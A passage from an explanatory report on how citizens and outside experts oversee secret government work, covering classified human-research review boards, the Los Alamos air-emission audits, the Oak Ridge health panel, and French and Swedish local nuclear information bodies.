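People without clearances may pose a different problem. DeGarmo described Heather in some detail from public sources, and the EECAP (2026) page with her August materials denies that she has ever received or passed on classified information. If researchers can assemble a sensitive picture from released documents, refusing clearances to board members will not prevent this and would only leave the board with fewer people who could recognize it.

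The Pinellas petition was still under review in late August, when SC&A offered to examine any new material. The board also has much work left elsewhere. In October, NIOSH was evaluating a petition from former workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Hematite, Missouri, as Inserra reported in *Hematite survivors, families seek officials' help*. They had filed it a year earlier.

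## Outside members on committees that review secret human research

Department of Energy rules reserve a seat for someone from outside government on the boards that review secret research on people. These boards review studies before they begin, whereas the radiation compensation board considers harm that workers may already have suffered. The review boards can also block a study, which the advisory bodies at Hanford and Oak Ridge could not do. The outside seat dates from an inquiry into Cold War experiments.

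### The inquiry into radiation experiments

In the early 1990s Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, wrote about radiation experiments that the Atomic Energy Commission had carried out on people, often without their consent, as Aftergood recounts in *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE* (2018). In January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. All 14 members were private citizens, but 13 were experts in fields such as bioethics, nuclear medicine, history and law, and only one represented the general public. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*.

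The committee spent about 18 months holding public hearings and collecting hundreds of thousands of pages of records. It had President Clinton's support, whereas the citizens who wanted Hanford's old records had to persuade a reluctant department. According to a U.S. Department of Energy summary, eight cabinet-level agencies helped with the search, and Clinton signed an order directing agencies to review and declassify thousands of documents, including some on radiation experiments. The committee needed declassification as well as clearances because it had to explain in public what the government had done.

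The committee's 925-page report came out in October 1995. According to AIP (1995), a physics institute, the committee concluded that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the damage caused by the secrecy and by later failures to deal honestly with the public.

The committee wanted secret human research, which was still legal, to be rare, but it did not ask for a ban. It wanted researchers to get every subject's consent, name the sponsoring agency, disclose that the project was classified and keep permanent records. It also wanted an "independent panel of nongovernmental experts and citizen representatives", all with clearances, to approve each project.

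The government's reply, the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Building Public Trust*, accepted the first four proposals, with an exception for naming the sponsor. Instead of the independent panel, it offered one nongovernmental member on the agency's own review board and a right of appeal. This was a large concession to the agencies, because the panel would have been made up entirely of outsiders, while the board might have only one among people who worked for the agency or its contractors.

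The committee had also asked for an independent panel to review any planned environmental release that involved secrecy, as Hanford's Green Run had. The working group refused, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency could already enforce the law and that a new panel would add bureaucracy for the sake of "extremely rare occurrences". The agency would keep a permanent file of its secret reviews and inform Congress on request. The point about enforcement is a good one, but the arrangement gives people living downwind no representative in the reviews.

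### The 1997 memorandum

Most federal research on people follows a shared policy called the Common Rule. Under it, an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to subjects and checks how researchers obtain consent, must approve a study before it starts. In March 1997 Clinton signed a memorandum on classified studies, which appeared as the Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). It told agencies to propose these changes to the Common Rule:

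- The board's unaffiliated member must be "a nongovernmental member with the appropriate security clearance".
- Nobody may waive informed consent, and no study may use the faster review that the Common Rule allows for some low-risk work.
- Researchers must tell subjects that the project is classified and explain what that means.
- Researchers must name the sponsoring agency. The agency's head can make an exception only if naming it could compromise intelligence sources or methods and the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life.
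- Any board member who opposes a study can appeal its approval to the head of the sponsoring agency, and then to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director can decide the case or convene a new board of cleared people from outside government.

The memorandum also required the agency head's personal approval for each classified study. Agencies had to report the number of studies and subjects every year, and the White House science office had to publish the totals. After one year, no agency could carry out classified human research unless it had adopted the new rules.

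The listed protections, including the outside seat and the appeal, were therefore only instructions to propose rules. The memorandum also created no right that a research subject or board member could enforce in court.

### Which terms became binding

The agencies appear never to have finished the joint rule. In January 2016, almost 19 years after the memorandum, the U.S. Department of Energy put its terms into an internal directive, *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016). The department's lawyers had first determined that the memorandum was still in effect, a step that would probably have been unnecessary if the Common Rule had already contained these terms.

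A U.S. Department of Energy directive binds the department's staff, and contractors through their contracts, but the department can rewrite it alone. It has done so twice, in *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019) and in a new version approved on August 5, 2026.

| | 1997 memorandum | 2016 notice | 2019 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside member with a clearance | Rule to be proposed | Required | Required | Required |
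| Waiver of consent | Ban to be proposed | Banned | Allowed for some minimal-risk studies | Allowed for some minimal-risk studies |
| Last stage of appeal | White House science director | White House science director | Science director or Director of National Intelligence | Science director or Director of National Intelligence |
| Final approval of a study | Head of agency | Senior official, who may first brief the Secretary | Senior official, who may first brief the Secretary | Senior official, who may first brief the Secretary |
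| Yearly numbers | Published | Sent to the science office | Sent to the science office, the intelligence director or both | No yearly summary required |

Both revisions kept the outside seat, but several of the protections around it became weaker. The change on consent is understandable because some studies analyze existing data on so many people that asking each of them may be impossible. The full board must still review these studies. The change to appeals is harder to defend because an intelligence agency may sponsor the study, though the wording seems to let the dissenting member choose the science director for the appeal.

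The earlier directives let a board request a waiver of the special requirements if it thought it could review a classified project thoroughly without using classified information. The 2026 order drops that provision, although the Secretary can still grant exemptions.

The Defense Department's rules are less clear. An older directive limited the department's boards to federal employees, people on temporary assignment to the government, and consultants, so an outsider would probably have had to become a consultant to the department. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research* lists later rules that require at least one voting member who is not a federal employee and allow any member who disagrees with the board to appeal to the Secretary of Defense.

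Both terms are weaker than the memorandum's. A state official or a defense contractor's employee could serve as the member who is not a federal employee, and appeals end with the Secretary, inside the department. Both terms also come from a 2011 instruction that the department replaced in 2020, so the university's list is poor evidence of the rules military boards must follow now. The department evidently still allows for classified human research. Duke University Health System's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) tells staff to report substantiated allegations about such studies to the department immediately.

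### The Department of Energy's classified board

The U.S. Department of Energy set up a central board for classified studies in 2012. According to the department's *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)*, the board meets monthly. It reviews human research, classified or not, that the department's laboratories do for intelligence agencies. It also reviews classified studies that involve several sites or come from a site without its own cleared board.

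Two officials co-chair the board, one from the department's program for protecting research subjects and the other from its counterpart at the weapons agency. Under the 2026 order, the department's intelligence office supplies the vice chair and the administrator. The institutional official, a senior executive in the Office of Science, appoints all the members. The department's web page names the co-chairs and the administrator, but not the outside member.

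The outside member can't be a current federal employee or work for one of the department's site contractors. A retired weapons scientist would qualify, so the outside member may not be a layperson. The member also needs a clearance, which could take a year for members of the compensation board, so it is tempting to choose somebody who has held one before.

### One secret study, from proposal to approval

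Suppose an intelligence agency wants a national laboratory to test classified software that identifies people by the way they walk, with 40 laboratory employees as volunteers. Under the current order and the board's published schedule, the study would go through these steps:

1. The intelligence office reviews the agency's plan of work, and must approve it before the study begins. Nothing prevents it from turning the plan down before the board has heard of it.
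2. The researchers send their application to the board three weeks before a monthly meeting.
3. The full board meets, with an unaffiliated member among the voters present. It considers the risks and whether employees might feel pressure to volunteer. It also decides whether they need classified information to give valid consent. A volunteer may not care how the software works, but may care a good deal about who will use it.
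4. The board votes, and a majority of the members present decides.
5. If the board approves, the institutional official decides whether the study can start, and may brief the Secretary of Energy first.
6. A member who opposed the approval can appeal to the institutional official, then to the Secretary, and finally to the White House science director or the Director of National Intelligence. Either director can decide the case or hand it to another board, made up of unaffiliated members "to the extent possible".

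The outside member can't stop the study alone. If a majority votes against it, however, the department's program heads can't approve it anyway.

The outside member can delay a study by staying away when no other unaffiliated member attends, because the committee then cannot vote. The institutional official could, however, appoint someone more willing to come. An appeal can also delay the study while the official considers it. But the order does not require a study to wait for the later stages of the appeal, so the 40 volunteers might finish before the White House decided.

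After that, the member can only object, and can't make the objection public or warn the volunteers about anything classified. The objection goes into permanent records that the public may never be able to read.

The same institutional official appoints the outside member, approves the study and hears the first appeal, so a member who appealed often could reasonably worry about reappointment. The order requires the official to keep reviews free of undue influence, but it does not set a fixed term for the outside member.

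The right to appeal is worth having because it lets a single member of the classified board require senior officials to consider an objection, whereas the department can ignore a minority opinion from a site board. The threat of an appeal may be enough to get a consent form rewritten. Members can appeal only approvals, so they can use the right to protect subjects but not to revive a study the board has rejected.

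All of this applies only if the work counts as research. The Common Rule's definition excludes "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence or defense missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. If officials put the walking software in that category, the board might never see it.

### What the public can count

The yearly figures that Clinton ordered would have given the public a rough idea of how much secret human research there was. Instead, the Department of Energy's numbers came out through Freedom of Information Act requests. Aftergood reported "a dozen" classified programs from a fiscal year 2017 list, most with uninformative names such as Moose Drool. The Black Vault's *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* (2026) counts ten on the same list.

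The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, requested the next list in March 2019 and received a single page in January 2026. The page lists 11 open projects for fiscal year 2018, although the article names 14, perhaps because some had closed. Four of the fully classified projects had 209 participants in total, and the largest, Tristan, had 99. For others, the page lists only "Big Data" instead of a number. It lists every project as minimal risk.

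These lists show that the research involved few projects and continued from year to year. They contain nothing on appeals, and no public count of appeals seems to exist. The department's 2016 reporting form has columns for a project's title, risk level, number of subjects and next review date, but none for votes, refusals or changes the board demanded. Even if the department had published every form on time, readers could not have learned from them whether an outside member had ever objected.

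It is therefore impossible to tell whether having an outside member works. If there have been no appeals, the reason may be that the boards are careful, that the outside members are timid, or that researchers fix problems before the vote. People outside the department also cannot check the minimal-risk ratings without knowing what happened to the subjects. The department could publish yearly totals of refusals, required changes and appeals without revealing anything about the studies.

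The 2026 order may make even the old lists harder to get, because it no longer requires the yearly summary. It does drop an exception that kept classified studies out of the department's database of human research, but it doesn't guarantee public access to those entries.

### The British defense committee

The British equivalent is closer to the panel the radiation committee wanted. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MODREC Suppliers Guidance Summary Document* (2022) describes an ethics committee of experts and lay people from outside the ministry, supported by ministry advisers. A separate committee checks the science. Once the ethics committee gives a favorable opinion, the sponsor can let the research begin, according to the ministry's *Apply for ethical approval for MOD research involving humans*.

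The UK Ministry of Defence's recruitment notice for medical experts, *Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC)* (2025), describes a committee of 16 members, who need security clearances. The new experts would serve for five years at £380 a day and would have to keep the studies they reviewed confidential. The clearances suggest that lay members may also see secret proposals, but the ministry's public documents do not confirm this. The UK government's *Annual statement on research integrity 2025 2026* reports that independent committees examined more than 50 defense research protocols that year. This total combines scientific and ethical review and does not separate secret studies from open ones.

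The ministry also helps choose the members. The selection panel for the new experts included a defense official and an officer from the military medical service. But the committee's chair led the panel, and one seat was held by the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in the health service. The American order does not require anyone from outside the department to help choose the outside member.

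## Technical experts who read restricted documents for citizens

The official who approves the studies also appoints the outside member of the Department of Energy's classified review board. Citizens can instead use an independent technical adviser who answers to them and whom they choose, or at least approve. The adviser reads the documents they can't and tells them as much as the rules allow.

Suppose the neighbors of a uranium plant want to know whether its filters work, but the test results would reveal how much uranium the plant handles. An adviser with a security clearance could read the results and report that the filters are good enough, or that nobody tested them for two years, without revealing the quantity.

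Neighbors who rely on a technical adviser to read restricted documents have to trust the adviser instead of the plant, which may not be much of an improvement. If the plant pays the adviser, it can stop paying when it dislikes the findings, and if it also picks the adviser, it can pick someone likely to agree with it. A classification officer may remove the one number the conclusion depends on. Even an honest adviser can be wrong, and the neighbors will have trouble finding out if they can't test any of the work.

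Getting the documents also takes time. The U.S. Department of Energy, in its *Access Handbook* (2003), told outside health researchers to allow time for slow declassification. Some records belonged to contractors, although the department's contracts gave it a right of access for health studies. Other records might no longer exist. An adviser on a one-year grant could run out of money while waiting for the files.

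### Alternatives to burning chemical weapons

The Army planned to incinerate the American stockpile of chemical weapons at the nine sites that stored it. Many people who lived nearby objected to the risk of toxic smoke. The sociologist Robert Futrell found that the Army in Kentucky controlled information tightly and was "mechanistic and dismissive" toward citizens, according to the National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015). Opponents at several sites formed a coalition in 1991. Williams, who directs a campaign group in California, credits Kentucky citizens with persuading Senator Mitch McConnell that other methods were possible, and recalls that the communities then joined forces to get a law through Congress (*Super Critical Water Oxidation and the ACWA Process*, 2015).

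The law created the Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment program, which had to demonstrate at least two alternatives to incineration. Assembled weapons are harder to destroy than tanks of chemical agent because they also contain explosives or rocket fuel.

The program worked through a group called the Dialogue, which brought together citizens from the affected communities, regulators, Army staff and national organizations. The Keystone Center, which had convened the talks that led to the site boards, ran the meetings. The Dialogue took part from the start, when the program was still deciding how to judge the technologies. The criteria covered how completely a process destroyed the agent, its safety for workers, its effects on health and the environment, and whether it was practical to build and run.

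Then companies submitted competing proposals for the contracts. Federal law forbids people with access to bids from disclosing them before the award, so the Dialogue's few dozen participants, who reported to community groups, could not all read the bids and continue to talk freely.

The program manager set up a four-member Citizens' Advisory Technical Team. According to the National Academies, its members worked directly with the program's technical staff and reported back to the citizens' groups and the rest of the Dialogue. The team seems to have been the way around the procurement rules, and its members would ordinarily have had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

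The team was easier to trust because the Dialogue had discussed the criteria before anyone judged the bids. If a team member reported that a proposal did badly on worker safety, everyone would know what standard the member was applying. The citizens still couldn't check whether the member had applied it correctly. But a delegate who has to explain a verdict against a published standard has less room to be careless, or to be swayed by rapport with the engineers, than one who just reports being satisfied.

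#### What Colorado and Kentucky used

The program chose chemical neutralization for both of its sites. At Pueblo, Colorado, workers mixed mustard agent with hot water to break it down, and bacteria digested most of what was left. At Blue Grass, Kentucky, they neutralized nerve agent with a caustic solution, which leaves a hazardous liquid called hydrolysate. The program planned to treat this liquid on site with supercritical water oxidation, which destroys organic chemicals in water so hot and pressurized that it is no longer an ordinary liquid or gas. Both sites also used heated detonation chambers for some weapons.

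The Kentucky plant later gave up on the supercritical water step and sent the hydrolysate to a commercial waste plant in Texas. The liquid had been a local concern for years, and the National Academies reported that by early 2008 the citizens' board in Kentucky had passed two resolutions about it, both by consensus. Access to the bids could help citizens choose a process, but not predict how well it would work a decade later. They would also have needed someone reading the engineering reports.

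The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2023, which prompted the Department of War's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*. The Army had burned the weapons at five of the nine sites. Two others held only bulk agent, which a separate program neutralized.

According to the National Academies, the program's office credits public involvement for its success in finding alternatives. Involvement probably did matter, but Congress decided to look for alternatives before the technical team existed, after years of protest by people who had no special access. The team's most likely contribution was to persuade suspicious communities that the Army had judged the alternatives fairly, and that is hard to separate from the effect of the Dialogue as a whole.

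Another Army program, for chemical weapons outside the main stockpile, initially modeled its advisory group on the Dialogue. By then, a spokeswoman for the citizens' coalition was suggesting that the original program might benefit from a national advisory body like that group.

### The Los Alamos audits

Citizens near Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico got their access from a court. Federal rules limit the dose to any member of the public from the laboratory's radioactive air emissions to 10 millirem a year, and prescribe how the laboratory must measure or estimate those emissions. The laboratory had been using a shielding factor that lowered its dose estimates. According to Makhijani and Arends in *Los Alamos Undergoes Clean Air Act Audits*, the Environmental Protection Agency disallowed the factor after John Stroud, of the Santa Fe group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety,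 formally questioned it.

The group sued the Department of Energy in 1994. The department admitted that 31 of the laboratory's 33 major stacks had not met the rules and settled in January 1997. It faced up to $2.5 billion in penalties, according to Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Facts About the Consent Decree Settling the Clean Air Act Lawsuit*.

The settlement provided for up to four independent audits. Its full text, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *DOE/CCNS Consent Decree & Settlement Agreement*, deals with most of the ways in which such an arrangement can go wrong:

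- **Choice.** Both sides agreed on John Till, whose firm also recalculated the Rocky Flats soil limit. Nobody on Till's team could have had a significant previous relationship with either side.
- **Money.** The Department of Energy paid, but into an account that the Justice Department ran. It could object to a budget of more than $100,000, but if talks failed it had to ask the court to decide. The first audit could cost at most $300,000.
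- **Access.** The auditors could see facilities and raw data promptly on request, subject to "reasonable security, safety and scheduling requirements". The citizens' group received free copies of every document that the department copied for the auditors.
- **Reporting.** Till decided what to examine. The department had ten days to send each report to the Environmental Protection Agency and the citizens' group, and to put a copy in a public reading room. The findings were not binding.

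The department also had to pay for the group's own experts to watch the auditors. The group chose Arjun Makhijani and Bernd Franke of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research. They couldn't serve on the audit team because they had worked on the lawsuit, but they went on the site visits, read documents and commented on drafts.

Till went further than the settlement required by opening the site visits to the public and to state and tribal governments. Only people with clearances could enter classified areas, and it is unclear which auditors or monitors had them. This may not have mattered much, because the audits mainly covered stacks, filters, wind and record-keeping. The Los Alamos case is therefore good evidence about who should choose and pay an expert, but weak evidence about whether an expert can report on secrets.

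#### What the auditors found

The first audit examined 1996, when the department said it had reached full compliance. Till's team found that the laboratory had broken the rules. Its records of the radioactive materials in some buildings were so poor that the auditors could not work out what sources had existed and therefore could not verify the emissions. They released this finding in May 1998, halfway through the audit, so that the laboratory could start fixing the problems.

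The laboratory never accepted that it had been out of compliance, and it did not change what it had certified to the Environmental Protection Agency. But it carried out most of the technical recommendations. Risk Assessment Corporation, Till's firm, reports that the laboratory made significant changes during the audits, many in response to the auditors. This is better evidence of influence than the agreeable replies site boards often receive, because the laboratory acted on the auditors' criticism even though it rejected that criticism.

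Makhijani and Franke agreed that the Los Alamos laboratory had broken the rules, but in *Monitoring Report of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research* (2000) they disputed the auditors' "considered judgment" that nobody had received more than 10 millirem. The disagreement was about the computer model CAP-88, which the laboratory used with the government's approval. The model assumes flat ground and a steady release all year, but the laboratory sits among mesas and canyons, and some of its releases came in short puffs.

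If a building releases a year's worth of radioactivity in one hour, a passer-by who is downwind at the time may breathe in much more than the yearly average suggests. For one possible release, the auditors calculated a dose to such a passer-by of 0.23 to 0.35 millirem. Makhijani and Franke had calculated a 3% chance that the dose would exceed 10 millirem. They suggested checking the wind speed, the distance and several other inputs, which the auditors had not fully documented. Even the auditors' figure was more than 100 times the 0.00169 millirem that the laboratory had reported from that source for the most exposed member of the public.

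A resident without training in physics could not have told which calculation was right. But having two sets of experts at least let the resident see that the answer depended on a few inputs and ask for them. If there had been only the auditors' report, perhaps no one would have questioned the "considered judgment".

In the second audit, which covered 1999, the auditors addressed part of the challenge by running a limited set of calculations with a model that allowed for the terrain. About 6% of the results were higher than the flat-ground model's, five of them by more than a factor of two, so the flat-ground model was usually but not always cautious at Los Alamos. The auditors found the laboratory in compliance, with a maximum dose of 0.32 millirem. The main beam of its largest source, a particle accelerator, was not running that year. In *Final Report of the Institute for Energy and Environmental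 Research* (Makhijani and Franke, 2000), the monitors called the audit's openness exemplary and did not expect that the dose had exceeded the limit. They still wanted the finding to be conditional because the laboratory had not calculated its uncertainty.

#### The end of the audits

The third audit covered 2001 and again found the laboratory in compliance. The settlement called for a fourth audit only if Till believed the third had found deficiencies serious enough to need correcting. He did not, so the audits ended, and in October 2003 a judge terminated the decree.

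In *Report of the Monitoring Team*, the monitors Makhijani and Franke (2002) listed four deficiencies they believed the auditors should have recognized. They mainly objected that the auditors had examined the office that compiled the emissions estimates, but not the hundreds of users of radioactive material who supplied its data. The office checked calculations and queried suspicious figures but did not review the users' logbooks. The auditors had interviewed no quality-assurance staff outside that office during the third audit.

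This objection seems reasonable to me, because an estimate can't be better than the data behind it. But the experts who raised it had worked for the plaintiffs and wanted the audits to continue. The monitors conceded that the dose was very unlikely to have exceeded the limit, so the dispute was more about whether the laboratory could prove it was safe than about whether it was. They lost, but their argument was public and detailed enough for another scientist to take up.

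Money also limited the first audit. Releasing the first findings early used up resources, and the auditors asked for more but did not get them, so they left some issues for the second audit. In exchange for access, the group had agreed not to sue over new violations until 90 days after the first audit was finished, which turned out to be almost three years after the settlement took effect.

The settlement gave local people some ways to check the air. The department had to run two more monitoring stations, in general locations it chose with the group, and share the raw data every quarter. It also paid for a five-day course in radiation detection for three people the group chose and for representatives of local governments and pueblos. Graduates could borrow detectors, and if they found something worrying, the department had to investigate and give them the data. These checks needed no clearances,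 but a hand-held meter would easily miss an extra 10 millirem a year, because natural background radiation in the United States is about 300.

### The Oak Ridge health panel

At Oak Ridge, secrecy was a much more direct obstacle. In 1991 the Department of Energy agreed to fund a Tennessee state study of whether releases from its Oak Ridge plants had harmed people nearby. The department provided about $14 million, but the state health department selected and managed the contractors who did most of the work. The state's health commissioner appointed a 12-member panel of technical experts and local citizens, the Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel, to oversee the contractors. The panel described its work in *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health* (1999).

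The contractors had to reconstruct how much of each contaminant had escaped and what dose people had received, as NIOSH does for individual workers. But important facts were still classified, including the amount of mercury at Y-12, which had used it in the 1950s and early 1960s to separate lithium-6, a material for thermonuclear weapons. The names of some substances that workers had used to make weapon parts were also classified, as was the way another plant had made the barriers it used to enrich uranium.

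The amount of mercury the plant received matters because investigators can estimate losses by subtracting what the plant still has or can account for. A foreign analyst could also use that amount to infer something about the scale of lithium production, which is presumably why it was secret.

Commercial confidentiality, as well as weapons secrecy, kept the public from learning about pollution in local creeks. In 1977 the contractor that ran the plant reported that about 2.4 million pounds of mercury had been released. The report was marked "business confidential", according to Salem Press, a reference publisher.

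#### Using clearances to get records released

Panel members who already held active Q clearances formed a subcommittee. They met with cleared staff from the department and its contractors to discuss classified matters, then told the full panel about "the general nature" of these discussions. The main weakness of this arrangement was that the other members and the public had to rely on a vague account.

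The panel briefly considered publishing a classified supplement to the first set of reports but decided against it. Members disagreed about whether it would help, and several felt they could not withhold relevant information and still expect the public to trust them.

The subcommittee had meanwhile found a better use for its access, which was to ask the department to review specific items for declassification. Its members could identify those items because they knew what the files contained, while citizens at Hanford had to request whole categories of records without knowing what was in them.

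The department declassified the total amount of mercury, about 24 million pounds, within the first six months of Secretary O'Leary's national review. In December 1997 it announced that it was releasing the names of all the formerly classified materials at its sites. The panel reported that by the end of the study, all the classified information the study had needed was public and included in the final reports.

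The panel credited its own "sustained and successful efforts" at persuasion and also praised the department's national review. It is hard to tell how much each contributed. A panel with the same clearances but a less willing secretary might have kept giving vague accounts of secret meetings. Even with a willing secretary, getting the names took until the end of 1997, more than five years after the panel first met.

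#### What the study changed

The contractors spent more than 15,000 hours systematically searching records in 44 collections, in addition to searching for particular items. Most of the collections at Y-12 contained classified documents, but some limits on access elsewhere were unrelated to weapons. At one records center, the searchers did not open an ethics office's boxes, and staff removed names from a sample of personnel files before the searchers read them, according to *Expanded Discussion of the Systematic Document Search Component*.

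The panel concluded that the releases had probably harmed some people, most likely children who drank milk from backyard cows and goats in the early 1950s, and unborn children whose mothers often ate fish from contaminated water. The contractors estimated that radioactive iodine had caused between six and about 80 extra cases of thyroid cancer. They also recalculated the uranium releases from Y-12 and got higher figures than the department's contractors had reported. The panel probably would not have published these findings if its purpose had been to reassure residents.

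Residents could attend every panel meeting, and some joined the arguments over methods. One argument was about how much uranium the wind had carried from Y-12 to Scarboro, an African American community less than half a mile away. The contractors estimated this by comparing air measurements in Scarboro with the plant's recorded releases, but the records were incomplete. The panel was divided, though a majority approved the method. The panel recommended releasing a harmless tracer from the plant and measuring how much reached the neighborhood, which would test the estimate without relying on the old records.

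The panel also worried that documents could disappear when contractors changed, so it asked the department to index the study's records and keep them in one secure place. Documents released during the study went to a public reading room in Oak Ridge, according to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Oak Ridge Health Studies*.

### Should citizens have a second expert?

The monitors at Los Alamos were an unusual extra safeguard. The radiation compensation board has a technical contractor to check the government's scientists, but its petitioners have no experts of their own to check the contractor. An obvious objection to paying for another set of experts is that there is no natural place to stop, because the monitors may need monitors too. The extra experts may also be partisan, and two contradictory technical reports may confuse residents more than one would.

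I think the objection is weaker than it looks, because the second set of experts does not have to be neutral or repeat the whole audit. Makhijani and Franke were useful partly because they had a reason to look for mistakes, and they could look because they had the auditors' documents. If they had been wrong about the puff releases, the auditors could have shown it in print. That is much harder with classified evidence, because neither side can publish the number that would settle the dispute, and the residents still can't judge the argument for themselves.

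The Oak Ridge panel's approach comes closer to solving that problem. Its cleared members used what they read to identify the facts other people needed, and then pressed for their release. When the agency releases those facts, citizens no longer have to take the expert's word for them. The process is slow, and it fails if the agency refuses or if the fact really is dangerous to release.

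## Legal rights to demand information from nuclear operators

The Oak Ridge panel got information released partly because the Secretary of Energy at the time favored openness. Citizens are in a stronger position if the law entitles them to an answer, as it does in France and Sweden and, to a much lesser extent, in American nuclear licensing. These rights tend not to cover officially secret information, so how much citizens can learn depends heavily on who decides what is secret.

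### The French right to ask

In France, anyone can ask a nuclear operator for the information it holds on the risks its work poses to health and the environment, and on what it does to reduce those risks. The operator must provide it, according to ASN, the country's nuclear safety regulator until 2025. The American Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, so someone who wants a power company's records can get them under the Act only if an agency holds a copy.

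French rules on environmental information generally allow one month for a reply, or two if the request is large or complicated. An operator can refuse in order to protect defense secrets, state security, public safety or business secrets, which include industrial processes and commercial strategy. The requester can then go to the Commission for Access to Administrative Documents, an independent authority. If the operator doesn't follow the commission's opinion, the requester can take the dispute to the administrative courts.

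Defense secrets are harder to challenge than business secrets because French judges ordinarily can't read classified files. They can ask the responsible minister to declassify a file. A separate commission advises the minister, but the minister decides, so in a dispute over information about a weapons site, the government may end up ruling on its own claim to secrecy.

### Local information commissions

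Under France's *LOI no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (Journal officiel, 2006), each civilian nuclear site has a local information commission to follow safety, radiation protection and the site's effects on people and the environment. Local elected officials hold at least half the seats. The other members include experts and people from environmental groups, labor unions and local business, as well as representatives of the neighboring country if the site is near a border. The regulator and the operator may attend, and the commissions publish their minutes, according to ASNR (2026), the regulator's successor.

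A commission can pay for expert studies, including studies of local illness, and have the site's discharges measured. The operator and the government must give it the documents it needs for its work. An amendment from Brottes, Le Déaut and colleagues (2006), now in the environment code, also requires the operator to tell the commission about any request for information within eight days of receiving it, and to send the commission its reply. The eight-day limit does not apply to answering the request, but the rule lets members notice if an operator keeps refusing the same kind of request.

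The French Parliament later gave commissions a right to visit after certain safety events. If the commission's president asks, the operator must show members the installation and explain what happened and how it has responded.

The operator can refuse a commission's request for information on the same grounds as a request from anyone else. Commission members get no clearances and no special access to defense secrets. Their advantages over an ordinary resident are mostly money for studies, regular contact with the operator and a better idea of what to ask.

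### Defense sites and Valduc

The 2006 law requires defense installations to inform the public, but under separate rules that take account of military needs. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, chairs their information commissions, whereas a local elected official chairs a civilian commission. According to ASN, there are 34 defense commissions and 35 civilian ones, so nearly half deal with sites where the most important facts may be secret.

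The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, runs the Valduc center north of Dijon, which makes parts for French nuclear weapons. People nearby have SEIVA, a local association for exchanging information about the center.

In the fall of 2010 a company discovered tritium on its premises. The source was equipment from Valduc that had earlier spent about six months at another company, in Bondoufle, south of Paris, and had contaminated that company too. The civilian and military safety authorities rated the event at level 2 on the international 0-to-7 scale. Early in 2011 SEIVA questioned Valduc's director about it, according to an opinion on the case by ANCCLI (2012), the national association of the local commissions.

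ANCCLI found "serious gaps" in how the center had managed contaminated equipment, and thought the event still raised many questions. The case is modest evidence of SEIVA's influence, since the safety authorities already knew about the contamination when SEIVA asked. But the question was a good one for a local body to press, because the reason contaminated equipment left the site is mostly a matter of housekeeping, unlike a legitimate secret such as the amount of tritium in a warhead.

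SEIVA also takes its own measurements. ASNR's *Livre blanc du Tritium & bilan des rejets de tritium* (2026) includes results from both the CEA and SEIVA on whether plants near Valduc were concentrating tritium. Burning a plant turns the hydrogen in its tissue into water, whose tritium level can be compared with levels in the air and the ground. If plants were concentrating tritium, that water should contain more of it than either source. The measured levels fell between the two, and the CEA found no sign of concentration. SEIVA didn't need permission to read secret files to take these measurements, but sampling plants outside the fence can't show why tritium escaped or whether more might.

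### The national committee on transparency

The 2006 law also set up a national committee, the HCTISN, which brings together members of parliament, local commissions, environmental groups, operators, unions, experts and officials. It can take up questions about public information on nuclear safety, but it only gives advice.

Secrecy had disrupted a public debate before the committee existed. According to CNDP, the national commission that runs such debates, several environmental groups withdrew in 2005 from debates on nuclear waste and a new reactor at Flamanville. They withdrew after the government answered requests that had begun with a question about a plane crashing into the reactor.

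The HCTISN adopted a report and recommendations on transparency and secrets, which it included in its account of its work in 2011. According to the Assemblée nationale, a representative of the committee presented the report at a parliamentary hearing on how to improve transparency. The committee could recommend better practice to ministers and operators, but it couldn't order anyone to release a document.

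The HCTISN's recommendations may not have reached many people. In a review of its first term, the committee reported notable progress on transparency but said its public audience was too small (HCTISN, 2014). In a joint statement for the law's twentieth anniversary, ANCCLI (2026) still listed the balance between transparency and secrecy as one of the committee's major subjects.

### Swedish local safety boards

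Sweden gives its strongest right to demand information from nuclear operators to local safety boards rather than individuals. It set up these boards at its nuclear plants in 1981, and each is a small state authority. Verneholt's (2022) review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *Översyn av lokala säkerhetsnämnder*, describes five boards with up to 13 members each. The government appoints the members from names that nearby municipalities put forward, and in practice they are local politicians. They count as lay members because they represent the community and need no nuclear expertise.

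On request, the operator must answer a board's questions and let it see available documents about safety and radiation protection. The operator must also show members around the plant if they need to see something there and safety rules allow the visit. American site boards do not have these rights.

Secrecy limits mainly what the boards can learn about physical protection, meaning guards, barriers and other defenses against attack. Lawmakers intended the boards to learn about this subject, and inform the public about it, only as far as secrecy allowed. Because the boards are state authorities, Sweden's secrecy law also binds their members. A member who learns protected information can't share it with the municipal council and must keep it secret even after leaving the board.

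The boards have no power over safety itself. The legislative history is explicit that only the regulator may demand or prescribe improvements. Verneholt thought the name "safety board" so misleading that he proposed "local transparency board" instead. The Forsmark board was still called a safety board in 2026.

#### What the boards ask

In April 2026, the operator of the Oskarshamn plant told the local board that it had shut down reactor 3 earlier than planned because of a faulty valve. The board asked how old the valves were. A company representative answered that they had been there since the plant started up, but that workers had maintained them continuously. Lokala säkerhetsnämnden's public minutes, *Protokoll* (2026), record the exchange. The reactor dates from 1985, so the valves were about 40 years old.

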